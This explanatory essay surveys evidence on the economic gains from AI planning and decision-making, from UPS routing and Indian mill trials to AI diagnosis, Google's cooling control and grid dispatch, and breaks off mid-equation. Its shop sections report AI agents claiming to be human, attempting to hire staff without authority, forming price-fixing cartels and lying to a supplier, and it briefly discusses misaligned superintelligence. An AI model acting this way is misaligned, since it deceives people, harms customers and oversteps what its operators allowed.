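# Economic and civilisational benefits of AI that decides and plans better than people

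## What it means to decide and plan better than people

How much an economy produces depends partly on its workers, land and machines, and partly on choices about how to use them, such as which machine to repair first, where to build a warehouse or which disease to study. AI systems already make some of these choices, and they make a few of them better than the best people do. If this became widespread, the same resources could yield more, and most goods might become so cheap relative to incomes that people had less reason to fight over them. Economists and AI researchers disagree greatly about how large the gain would be. Some expect slightly faster growth, while others think world output could grow by 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the modern rate.

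### A delivery company's choices

A parcel company has to put each van's stops in order every morning, and every few years it has to settle where to put its next depot. Both are decisions, meaning choices among several options, usually without certainty about the outcome. The order of stops is also a plan. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines planning as finding a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, and adds that the right action now depends on what comes later. For example, a driver who always goes to the nearest customer next may reach noon with half the parcels still to deliver across a river.

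Before a computer can help, somebody has to write the problem down. The NEOS Guide's *Guide to Optimization*, an online reference on the mathematics of finding the best option, splits this work into three parts. The objective is the quantity to maximise or minimise, which for a delivery route might be total driving time. The variables are the unknowns, such as the order of the stops. The constraints determine which answers are allowed. For example, a van holds only so much, and some customers are home only before ten.

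Even this simplified version is hard. Twenty stops can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, more than the number of seconds since the Earth formed, and the average UPS driver makes 120 stops a day, according to the trade publication Trellis. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that routing problems are "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, programs find very good routes without proving that they are the best.

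The depot decision involves uncertainty. Suppose a site north of the city would earn the company $6 million if a planned housing estate goes ahead and lose it $4 million if not, with an even chance of each. The expected value of building there is half of $6 million minus half of $4 million, or $1 million, which is better than doing nothing. Choosing the option with the highest expected value is the standard rule of decision theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) stresses that "value" here means value according to whoever is choosing. The most profitable site may be a bad one for the neighbours. So "better than people" makes sense only for a stated task and goal. Superhuman decision-making means choosing actions that achieve that goal better than the best people or human organisations would.

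### Three different claims

Writers on AI often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a system beats people at one bounded task. AlphaGo has done this for years at the board game Go, and AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose language models have caught up in planning more recently. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several generations of models on new puzzles modelled on an international planning competition, and checked every answer with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the strongest purpose-built planning software, even when the meaningful names in the puzzles were scrambled so that it could rely only on the logic. The paper didn't compare the models with people, though, and every puzzle stated its goal and rules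 explicitly.

A much larger claim is that AI would make most economic decisions better than people, including how to set prices, whom to hire, where to invest and which supplier to trust. Few of these decisions have a written objective, and much of the relevant evidence is known to individuals but not recorded. A system could therefore win every routing contest and still be a poor manager. AI systems are also better at some kinds of mental task than others. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a test of ten kinds of mental ability on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, with strong results in mathematics and writing and weak ones in storing long-term memories.

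Superintelligence, the largest of the three, means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including deciding and planning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a stricter definition. The superintelligence it describes would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would do the work perhaps ten times faster.

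Evidence for the small claim does little to support the large ones, but much economic benefit requires only that the small claim be true.

### How better decisions turn into benefits

The most obvious gain is less waste. UPS, the American parcel carrier, built a planner called ORION that gives each driver an ordered list of stops in the morning. *UPS On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation (ORION) Project*, an account from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, put the system's cost at $250 million and its savings at more than $320 million by December 2015. It projected savings of $300–400 million a year once all 55,000 American drivers used the system. UPS also expected to drive 100 million fewer miles a year, according to INFORMS, which is only about seven miles per driver per working day but adds up across a fleet that large. The annual figures were projections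 and were not based on a controlled trial. Delivering the same parcels with less fuel and fewer hours raises productivity, which is output per unit of input.

If the parcel company could know in advance whether the housing estate would go ahead, it would build only if the answer was yes. It would then have an even chance of earning $6 million, which averages out at $3 million. Without the forecast its average is $1 million, so a perfect forecast is worth $2 million. A less reliable forecast is worth less, and one that would never change the company's decision is worth nothing, however accurate.

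A single decision-maker cannot remove every kind of waste. Two rival carriers may send half-empty vans down the same street when one van would do. To share a van, they would have to find each other, agree on a price and check that neither cheats. Economists call the cost of doing this a transaction cost, and where it exceeds the saving, the vans stay half empty. Public goods are a harder case. A storm warning serves everyone in the storm's path, and it is hard to keep it from people who did not pay, so each person is tempted to let others pay. AI that lowered transaction costs, or found terms that all sides could accept, would help with both problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), count tools for coordination and competent government among the main benefits of advanced AI, alongside longer healthy lives and "a lifestyle that today's billionaires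 would envy" for everyone.

The largest hopes rest on faster discovery. Better route planning can cut running costs only to those of the best possible route with today's van, but a better battery would cut them further. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect progress to speed up greatly in mathematics and computational biology, where researchers can do much through thinking and simulation, and less in particle physics or drug development, which require slow and expensive experiments.

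### Limits that no decision-maker escapes

More intelligence does not supply facts that nobody has recorded. UPS's first routing algorithms did well in the laboratory but, INFORMS reports, were hard to put into practice. The company then spent about three years field-testing its routing system, ORION. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) explains that experienced drivers leave the planned route because they know where they can park, which streets are too narrow and where traffic is slow. Drivers use this tacit knowledge but cannot easily write it down.

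Some of what guides experts' decisions can be recovered from their past choices. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) assume that each choice was nearly the best available, given hidden costs and habitual rules that the expert may break for a large enough gain. A program then searches for the costs and rules that bring the observed choices closest to the best. Learning both the costs and the rules improved predictions of experts' choices on staff shifts, production planning and real Amazon delivery routes. But the method needs a record of past decisions by skilled people, which may not exist for a new kind of problem.

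Chaotic systems set another limit. In the weather, and perhaps in economies, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until the forecast is useless. A better forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't make them exact. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting state twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by only two days, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely extends it by about twenty.

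Physical processes also cause delays. Concrete takes time to set and crops take time to grow, and Genewein and colleagues point out that an experiment has to run in real time if nobody can simulate it well enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions to delay important decisions too, even when excellent AI advice is available.

Disagreement about goals is a different kind of limit, because no measurement would settle it. The parcel company wants cheap land, the neighbours want quiet and the city wants jobs. A very capable planner could work out what each of them would lose at each site, and might find a site that all three prefer to the present plan. If there is no such site, somebody has to decide whose loss matters more. The usual measures of value do not help here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains: two people may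 rank three holidays in the same order, even though the top choice is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. A similar problem arises in weighing rewards soon against rewards later. Genewein and colleagues note that even the theoretically ideal agent needs a rule for this, and that no single rule is correct for tasks without an end.

It is unclear how much fundamental limits would constrain a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", concede that their list of such limits is little help in predicting whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

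### Growth and compounding

Economic growth is the yearly rise in an economy's total output of goods and services. It matters so much in this debate because it compounds, with each year's increase building on the last. Output growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2 per cent, about 5 years at 15 per cent and a little over two and a half years at 30 per cent. Over a decade, an economy grows to 1.2 times its original size at 2 per cent, about 4 times at 15 per cent and almost 14 times at 30 per cent.

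If better routing and scheduling cut every firm's costs by a tenth, output would rise once and then keep growing at the old rate. To sustain growth of 15 per cent a year, an economy would have to find new improvements on that scale every year, which is why forecasts of very fast growth rely much more on discovery and automated production than on cost savings. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), however, cites figures showing that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain, slowed in rich countries from 1.5 per cent a year in the 1970s to 1.0 per cent in 2016.

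Enough growth would reduce scarcity, the condition in which people want more of a thing than there is, so that more for one means less for another. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He illustrated compound growth by tracing Britain's foreign investments to treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580, and reckoned that each pound of it had become £100,000 at 3¼ per cent interest. If there were no important wars or increase in population, he thought, the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or nearly solved, and a fifteen-hour week might be work enough. He made an exception for the wish to be superior to others, which he thought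 might be insatiable. Working hours have fallen by only about a quarter since then, according to *Ten Hard Problems*. Keynes expected growth to come from capital and steady technical improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good brought to prominence the idea that a machine might make the improvements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued that it could design still better machines. An earlier writer had put Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good thought a million times that might not be extravagant for the machine, though he was uncertain whether its value would be positive or negative.

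### The assumption about goals

Most optimistic accounts assume that the system pursues the goals people give it, which AI researchers call alignment. I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that such machines might bring either utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Alignment can fail in two ways. A system may end up with aims that nobody intended, or it may pursue exactly the goal people specified when they specified the wrong one. For example, a delivery planner told only to minimise miles does best by delivering nothing, so it must also be told that every parcel has to arrive. People would notice that mistake within hours, but if a system plans better than anyone who might check its plans, its mistakes may go unnoticed for much longer.

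The benefits of AI that decides better than people depend on its goals and on who controls it. A system that is better at reaching goals is also better at reaching bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is not enough, because whoever controls an obedient superintelligence could use it to seize power.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that a superintelligence might be misaligned and out only to enrich itself, but questions whether it would take everything. Where people can flee to a rival system, competition restrains it. If it has a monopoly, it gains more by taxing a productive population than by ruining one. Even with no long-term stake, it may prefer to trade, because people can withhold what they have not yet produced. Thompson therefore thinks catastrophe is far from certain, but human welfare is lower in each successive case,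 and people kept alive by a machine for their output would have far less than the abundance Keynes had in mind.

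## Trials of better decisions in factories, small businesses and clinics

Businesses usually get new machines and better decisions at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each adds. Measuring the effect of better decisions alone requires changing how a business is run without changing its equipment. A group of economists did this in Indian textile mills, with human consultants supplying the better decisions.

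### Seventeen Indian textile firms

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of a trial that began in 2008 with 17 firms near Mumbai, which wove cotton cloth in 28 plants and had about 270 employees each. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes dirty, disorganised factory floors and yarn stores that often had no storage system in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Cloth was so often stained or torn that checking and mending it occupied 19 per cent of the workforce.

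Consultants from an international firm spent a month at each plant in the trial, diagnosing its problems. They then stayed four more months at the treatment plants, which the researchers had picked at random, to help managers carry out the advice. The control plants got only the diagnosis. Most of the advice was ordinary. Managers began to log every defect, meet daily to review the log, and record how much yarn they had in store. A manager who knows which loom keeps staining the cloth can repair it, and then needs fewer people to clean the cloth.

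Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, output rose by 9.4 per cent, and each plant made roughly $325,000 more profit a year. The consultants worked at a reduced rate, but the extra profit would have covered even their full fee of about $250,000 in about nine months. The control plants, which had received only the diagnosis, mostly didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. The exact percentages are uncertain because the trial included so few firms.

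Bloom and colleagues attribute the owners' failure to act on such profitable advice earlier mainly to a lack of information. Owners had never heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Competition didn't drive badly run mills out of business because well-run ones were slow to expand. Owners were reluctant to trust outsiders with a plant, so the number of male relatives available to manage predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

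Four of the researchers returned nine years after the trial and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still clearly ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few to other firms. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were among the most common reasons given for dropping practices. Software could keep such routines going when a manager leaves, though a director would still have to act on its reports.

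### Moving labour and capital to better plants

Badly run mills also hold on to workers and looms that a better mill could use more productively. Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much output this costs. (TFP stands for total factor productivity.)

Suppose an extra bundle of labour and capital would bring in $150 at one plant and $100 at another in the same industry. Moving a bundle from the second plant to the first adds $50 of output without new workers or machines. Without obstacles, the first plant would grow, and its price would fall as it sold more, until the two figures were equal. Hsieh and Klenow therefore took a wide spread in revenue per bundle as a sign of some obstacle, such as cheap credit for firms with connections or a legal limit on a firm's size.

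They converted the spread into lost output with a model in which each plant makes its own variety of a product. If the plants' figures follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the loss of productivity, also in logarithms, is

(σ / 2) × V

where V is the variance of the logarithm of revenue per bundle. The other term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily buyers switch from one plant's product to another's. Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. The standard deviation was 0.67 in India in 1994 and 0.49 in the United States in 1997, so the losses come to 0.673 and 0.360. The difference of 0.313 means that Indian manufacturing would produce about 37 per cent more if it allocated labour and capital as well as American manufacturing did. With the actual plant data in place of the bell curve, Hsieh and Klenow put the gain at 40–60 per cent for India and 30–50 per cent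 for China.

The method treats every recorded difference between plants as real. If a plant's bookkeeper leaves out a third of the workers, the plant looks more productive than it is, and the model shows a false gain from sending it more workers. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, looked for such errors by following plants over time. When a plant's high revenue per bundle comes only from a recording error, its revenue responds less to extra inputs. Correcting for this lowered the potential gain from perfect allocation by 20 per cent in India and by 60 per cent in the United States. The correction makes all the estimated gains smaller, but it doesn't bring India any closer to the American benchmark, because it improves measured allocation more in the United States.

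Rotemberg and White (2017), in *Measuring Cross-Country Differences in Misallocation*, point out that the US Census Bureau corrects odd-looking answers before researchers see them, partly with the help of tax records. The answers that American plants originally gave are much more spread out than the corrected ones, so some of the American lead in the comparison may come from tidier data.

Even where the spread in returns to capital is real, a better decision-maker might not be able to remove it. Plants take time to build, and demand may have moved elsewhere by the time one opens. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2014), in *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation*, found that industries with more volatile productivity also have a wider spread. Volatility explained 80–90 per cent of the differences in that spread between industries and countries. A planner who could neither foresee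 the changes nor build faster would do no better. The 40–60 per cent figure for India is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and much of it would depend on governments and banks changing their rules.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Few small businesses can afford months of consulting, but an AI adviser costs very little. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports a five-month trial of one with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned some owners an AI mentor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide.

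On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well beforehand did about 15 per cent better with it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. These figures come from a later revision of the paper; the first draft had 20 and 10 per cent. The researchers first thought the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. In the revision, they found that neither the questions nor the answers explained the gap, and they attributed it to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out. For example, a chatbot might tell a shopkeeper to advertise, open earlier and cut prices. A shopkeeper who knows the business well may see that only advertising suits it, while a less able one may cut prices and lose money on every sale.

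GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model would probably give better advice. Better advice would help less if the main difficulty is choosing among suggestions and acting on them. The Indian mills that got only a diagnosis also fell short there.

### Diagnosis, simulated and real

Larger tests of AI advice have since been done in medicine, where experts can usually tell whether a decision was right. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version. The system gets two or three sentences about a patient and may then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case record and reveals only what the system asks for.

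MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" ranks the three most likely diseases, and "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks the tests that would best tell them apart. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis, "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that add little, and "Dr. Checklist" looks for inconsistencies. As with the parcel company's forecast, a test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An OpenAI model without the panel suspected a reaction to antibiotics, spent $3,431 on a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis. The panel asked whether the man had swallowed any sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test, and spent $795.

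The *Science* study used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO got 83 per cent of them right, against 36 per cent for physicians who could consult textbooks and websites and 22 per cent for physicians who could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the estimated cost of visits and tests for the hard cases:

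| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the lead over the physicians comes from the language model itself. The panel adds about four percentage points and mainly saves money.

The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they were mostly generalists working alone, and in a hospital they would send such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so those cases cannot show how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. When a participant orders a test that the patient never had, the second language model makes up a plausible result. The simulation includes the price of each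 test but not the pain, risk or waiting. It also ends with the diagnosis, so it doesn't cover treatment or recovery. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

A trial in Kenya has already tested a different, simpler tool with real patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a language model to its electronic records to warn clinicians of possible mistakes. An earlier study of 39,849 visits by OpenAI and Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinicians and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks.

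Experts who reviewed a sample of the records found better diagnoses and treatment plans where clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0 per cent of the other clinicians' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to about five fewer failures per thousand patients, but the range of uncertainty included no effect. So few treatments fail in ordinary primary care that, according to the medical reference service epocrates, detecting a modest improvement would take more than 100,000 patients. The model cost four cents per patient, or about $8 for each failure avoided if the estimate of five per thousand is right.

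Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and disregarded it in almost a quarter. The experts thought the clinician's choice of whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

### AI that runs a shop

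If people choose badly among good suggestions, one remedy is to let the AI act on its own. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business settings. They put Claudius, a version of Anthropic's Claude model, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money in its first months. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

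Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a product before quoting a price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic.

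Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash tended to miss the same problems as Claudius. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, neither agent noticed that American law has banned such contracts since 1958, and a staff member had to point it out. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

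An AI shopkeeper did much worse away from Anthropic's staff. According to the technology site Futurism, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got theirs to order a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and it went broke after starting with $1,000.

Most of a shopkeeper's daily decisions are easy, and current models get most of them right. Running a shop is harder because mistakes add up, some are much larger than others, and customers look for them. Tests made of separate questions don't measure these effects. An agent that makes fifty decisions a week, with a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, will get through a week without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time, and through four weeks about 13 per cent of the time. If a can of drink makes 50 cents profit, selling one metal cube at $50 below cost wipes out the profit on a hundred cans. Once one customer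 has found an argument that gets a discount, others will use it too, so an agent's worst decision may matter more than its average one.

Anthropic suspects that many of the errors came from how it trains its models. Claude is trained to be helpful, and Claudius treated customers as a friend would. Getting better at finding suppliers would not fix this mismatch of objectives.

Andon Labs built a simulation to compare models under the same conditions. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's guide to the current version, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, five times over, and has to cope with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Models start with $500 and are scored on the average amount of money they have at the end. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the table in early 2026, finished with about $8,000, far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs had calculated a good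 strategy could earn in the year.

In another version of the test, several models run competing machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a round from the summer of 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that they would share a busy street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations and falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price.

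Andon Labs has since let AI agents manage physical shops. One agent, Mona, has brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. That figure does not account for costs, and Mona lost money on at least one event.

The cartels make profit harder to use as a measure of good decisions. The extra 17 per cent in the Indian mills came from less spoiled cloth and less idle yarn, so the same workers and looms produced more. When the operators of two vending machines agree to charge more for the same drink, their profits also rise, but the extra money comes from customers and no more is produced.

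## Machine control of cooling plants, computing fleets and power grids

Engineers can check an AI system that runs a cooling plant, a fleet of computers or a power grid against a physical quantity, such as the electricity used. This is a more direct measure than a shop's profit, which can rise because customers pay more. Cooling plants, computing fleets and power grids have run on automatic rules for decades, and they contain much less obvious waste than the Indian mills did. Most of the savings so far are small percentages of very large totals.

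### Google's cooling controller

The computers in a data centre turn almost all their electricity into heat. The centre removes this heat with chillers, which are large refrigerators for water, and cooling towers, which cool water partly by evaporation. Operators have to decide how many of each to run and how hard. Running the towers harder uses more power but can save even more in the chillers, and the best balance changes with the weather.

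Google first used machine learning to advise the people who ran its cooling plants. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers used. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the plant within its limits. In tests at a working data centre, cooling took 40 per cent less energy. The site's overhead, all the electricity that didn't go to the computers, fell by only 15 per cent because it also includes electrical losses that better cooling does not affect.

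Operators had to carry out the recommendations themselves, and they found this too much work. By 2018 Google let the system set the controls. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system, which runs in Google's cloud, collects a snapshot of the sensor readings.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
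3. The system discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits, and those whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. It picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against a separate set of limits and then carries it out.

Operators can take back control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules. In the first nine months, the savings in electricity per unit of cooling, compared with the plants' past performance, grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent. Google had confined the system to a narrow range of settings and expected larger savings once it widened the range. One operator was surprised that the system had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

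Google reported both results itself, and the 2018 figure compares the system with earlier years, when the weather and equipment may have been different. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the 40 per cent claim because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody else could reproduce it. The paper also cites savings of 14–21 per cent from a more recent system in a working data centre.

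The percentages also apply only to cooling. If cooling uses a tenth of a site's electricity, cutting that use by 30 per cent saves 3 per cent of the total, which is still worthwhile at a large site.

### A controlled test with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter test at two sites, where Google and DeepMind worked with Trane Technologies, a maker of building controls. The AI system and Trane's ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's choices would not affect the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI system used 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats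 and a clinic. Trane's controller was harder to beat than usual because engineers had tuned it just before the test.

Every five minutes the system ran 100,000 combinations of settings through its neural networks. Several networks made each prediction, and the system treated a combination as riskier when the networks disagreed. It mostly chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but now and then it tried a less certain one to learn.

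It needed to experiment because the ordinary controller followed fixed rules and never changed many of its settings, so the old records contained no evidence of what other settings would have done. Networks trained on those records often made no use of the settings and predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather. New data came in slowly, at about 300 readings a day.

The people who ran the buildings could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but nobody had ever asked them to write down every limit in advance. The final list had 83 entries, which sometimes contradicted one another and left no permitted setting. UPS had the same difficulty with its drivers' knowledge of streets and parking, but here the experts were available to correct the list.

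Luo and colleagues found smaller savings on hot days and when demand for cooling was high. They suggest that equipment running close to its maximum leaves the control system few choices. Many power grids are also under most strain on hot afternoons, so a system like this may save a fair amount of fuel over a year without much reducing the number of power stations the grid needs.

Space cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity, so saving 9–13 per cent of that would cut world electricity use by roughly 1 per cent. But much of that electricity powers small air conditioners, which have no chillers and cooling towers to coordinate. The evidence is also still thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane work as two field experiments, not as proof of a lasting, widespread rollout. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026)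 finds that researchers often report how well a model predicts without measuring how much energy its predictions save.

### A rule for placing computing jobs

Google also has to decide which of its computers runs each job. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, so if a machine has no processor capacity left while half its memory is free, no further job can use that memory. Engineers call this memory stranded. Packing jobs to strand as little as possible is a version of the bin-packing problem, which is hard for the same reason as planning UPS's routes. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* adds that the scheduler often doesn't know how long a job will last.

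Google found a better rule with AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the part to improve and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and gives them to a language model along with their scores. The model proposes an edit, and AlphaEvolve applies it, scores the new version, stores it and repeats the process. It runs easy tests first, so that bad versions waste little computing time. The database keeps a variety of versions as well as the best ones, because an odd version with a mediocre score may contain an idea that leads to a much better program.

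The language model can make many mistakes without doing harm, since a bad edit just gets a low score. But the method works only when a program can do the scoring, which Novikov and colleagues say rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

For Google's scheduler, the scoring program was a simulation of the company's data centres that used records of past jobs. The rule that came out of the search fits on a few lines. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and m its memory requirement divided by the machine's free memory. The machine's score is

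−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other objectives. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would use up processors and memory in the same proportion. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

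| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 cores, 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 | 4 cores, 72 GB |
| B | 10 cores, 20 GB | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.8 | 6 cores, 12 GB |

The job goes to machine B because one more job of the same kind on machine A would take the last cores and leave 64 GB of memory unusable.

The new rule beat the old one on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, and Google then deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The rule has little scope to do damage because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose because it worked better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

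The value of a percentage gain depends on the size of the operation, so a large percentage can be worth far less than a small one. In a fleet of a million machines, a gain of 0.7 per cent equals the work of 7,000 machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent and saves over 15,000 kilometres a year. UPS, by comparison, expected to save 100 million miles.

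### Choosing which power stations run

Grid operators face a similar problem with higher stakes. Electricity is expensive to store, so the power going into a grid has to match the power coming out at every moment. Economic dispatch means setting each power station's output to minimise total cost.

Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts. A distant power station can supply up to 200 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, which is one megawatt for one hour. A station in the town charges $50. The only line from the distant station to the town can carry 100 megawatts, so the cheapest plan is to take 100 megawatts from the distant station and 50 from the local one, which costs $4,500 an hour. If the line could carry all 150 megawatts, the town would pay $3,000 an hour. Each extra megawatt of line capacity, up to that point, would save $30 an hour, which economists call the line's shadow price.

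No dispatcher, however clever, can get the cost below $4,500 an hour with this line. But one who is unsure how much the line can safely carry may send only 80 megawatts through it, which raises the cost to $5,100. In that case, better calculation could save the town up to $600 an hour, and a line with 50 megawatts more capacity would save another $1,500.

On a real grid, operators cannot choose which line the power takes. It spreads over every available path according to the laws of physics, so raising output at one station may overload a line a long way off. Nearly all grids use alternating current, in which the voltage rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. If a line's resistance is small enough to ignore, the power flowing along it is

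P = (V₁V₂ / X) × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

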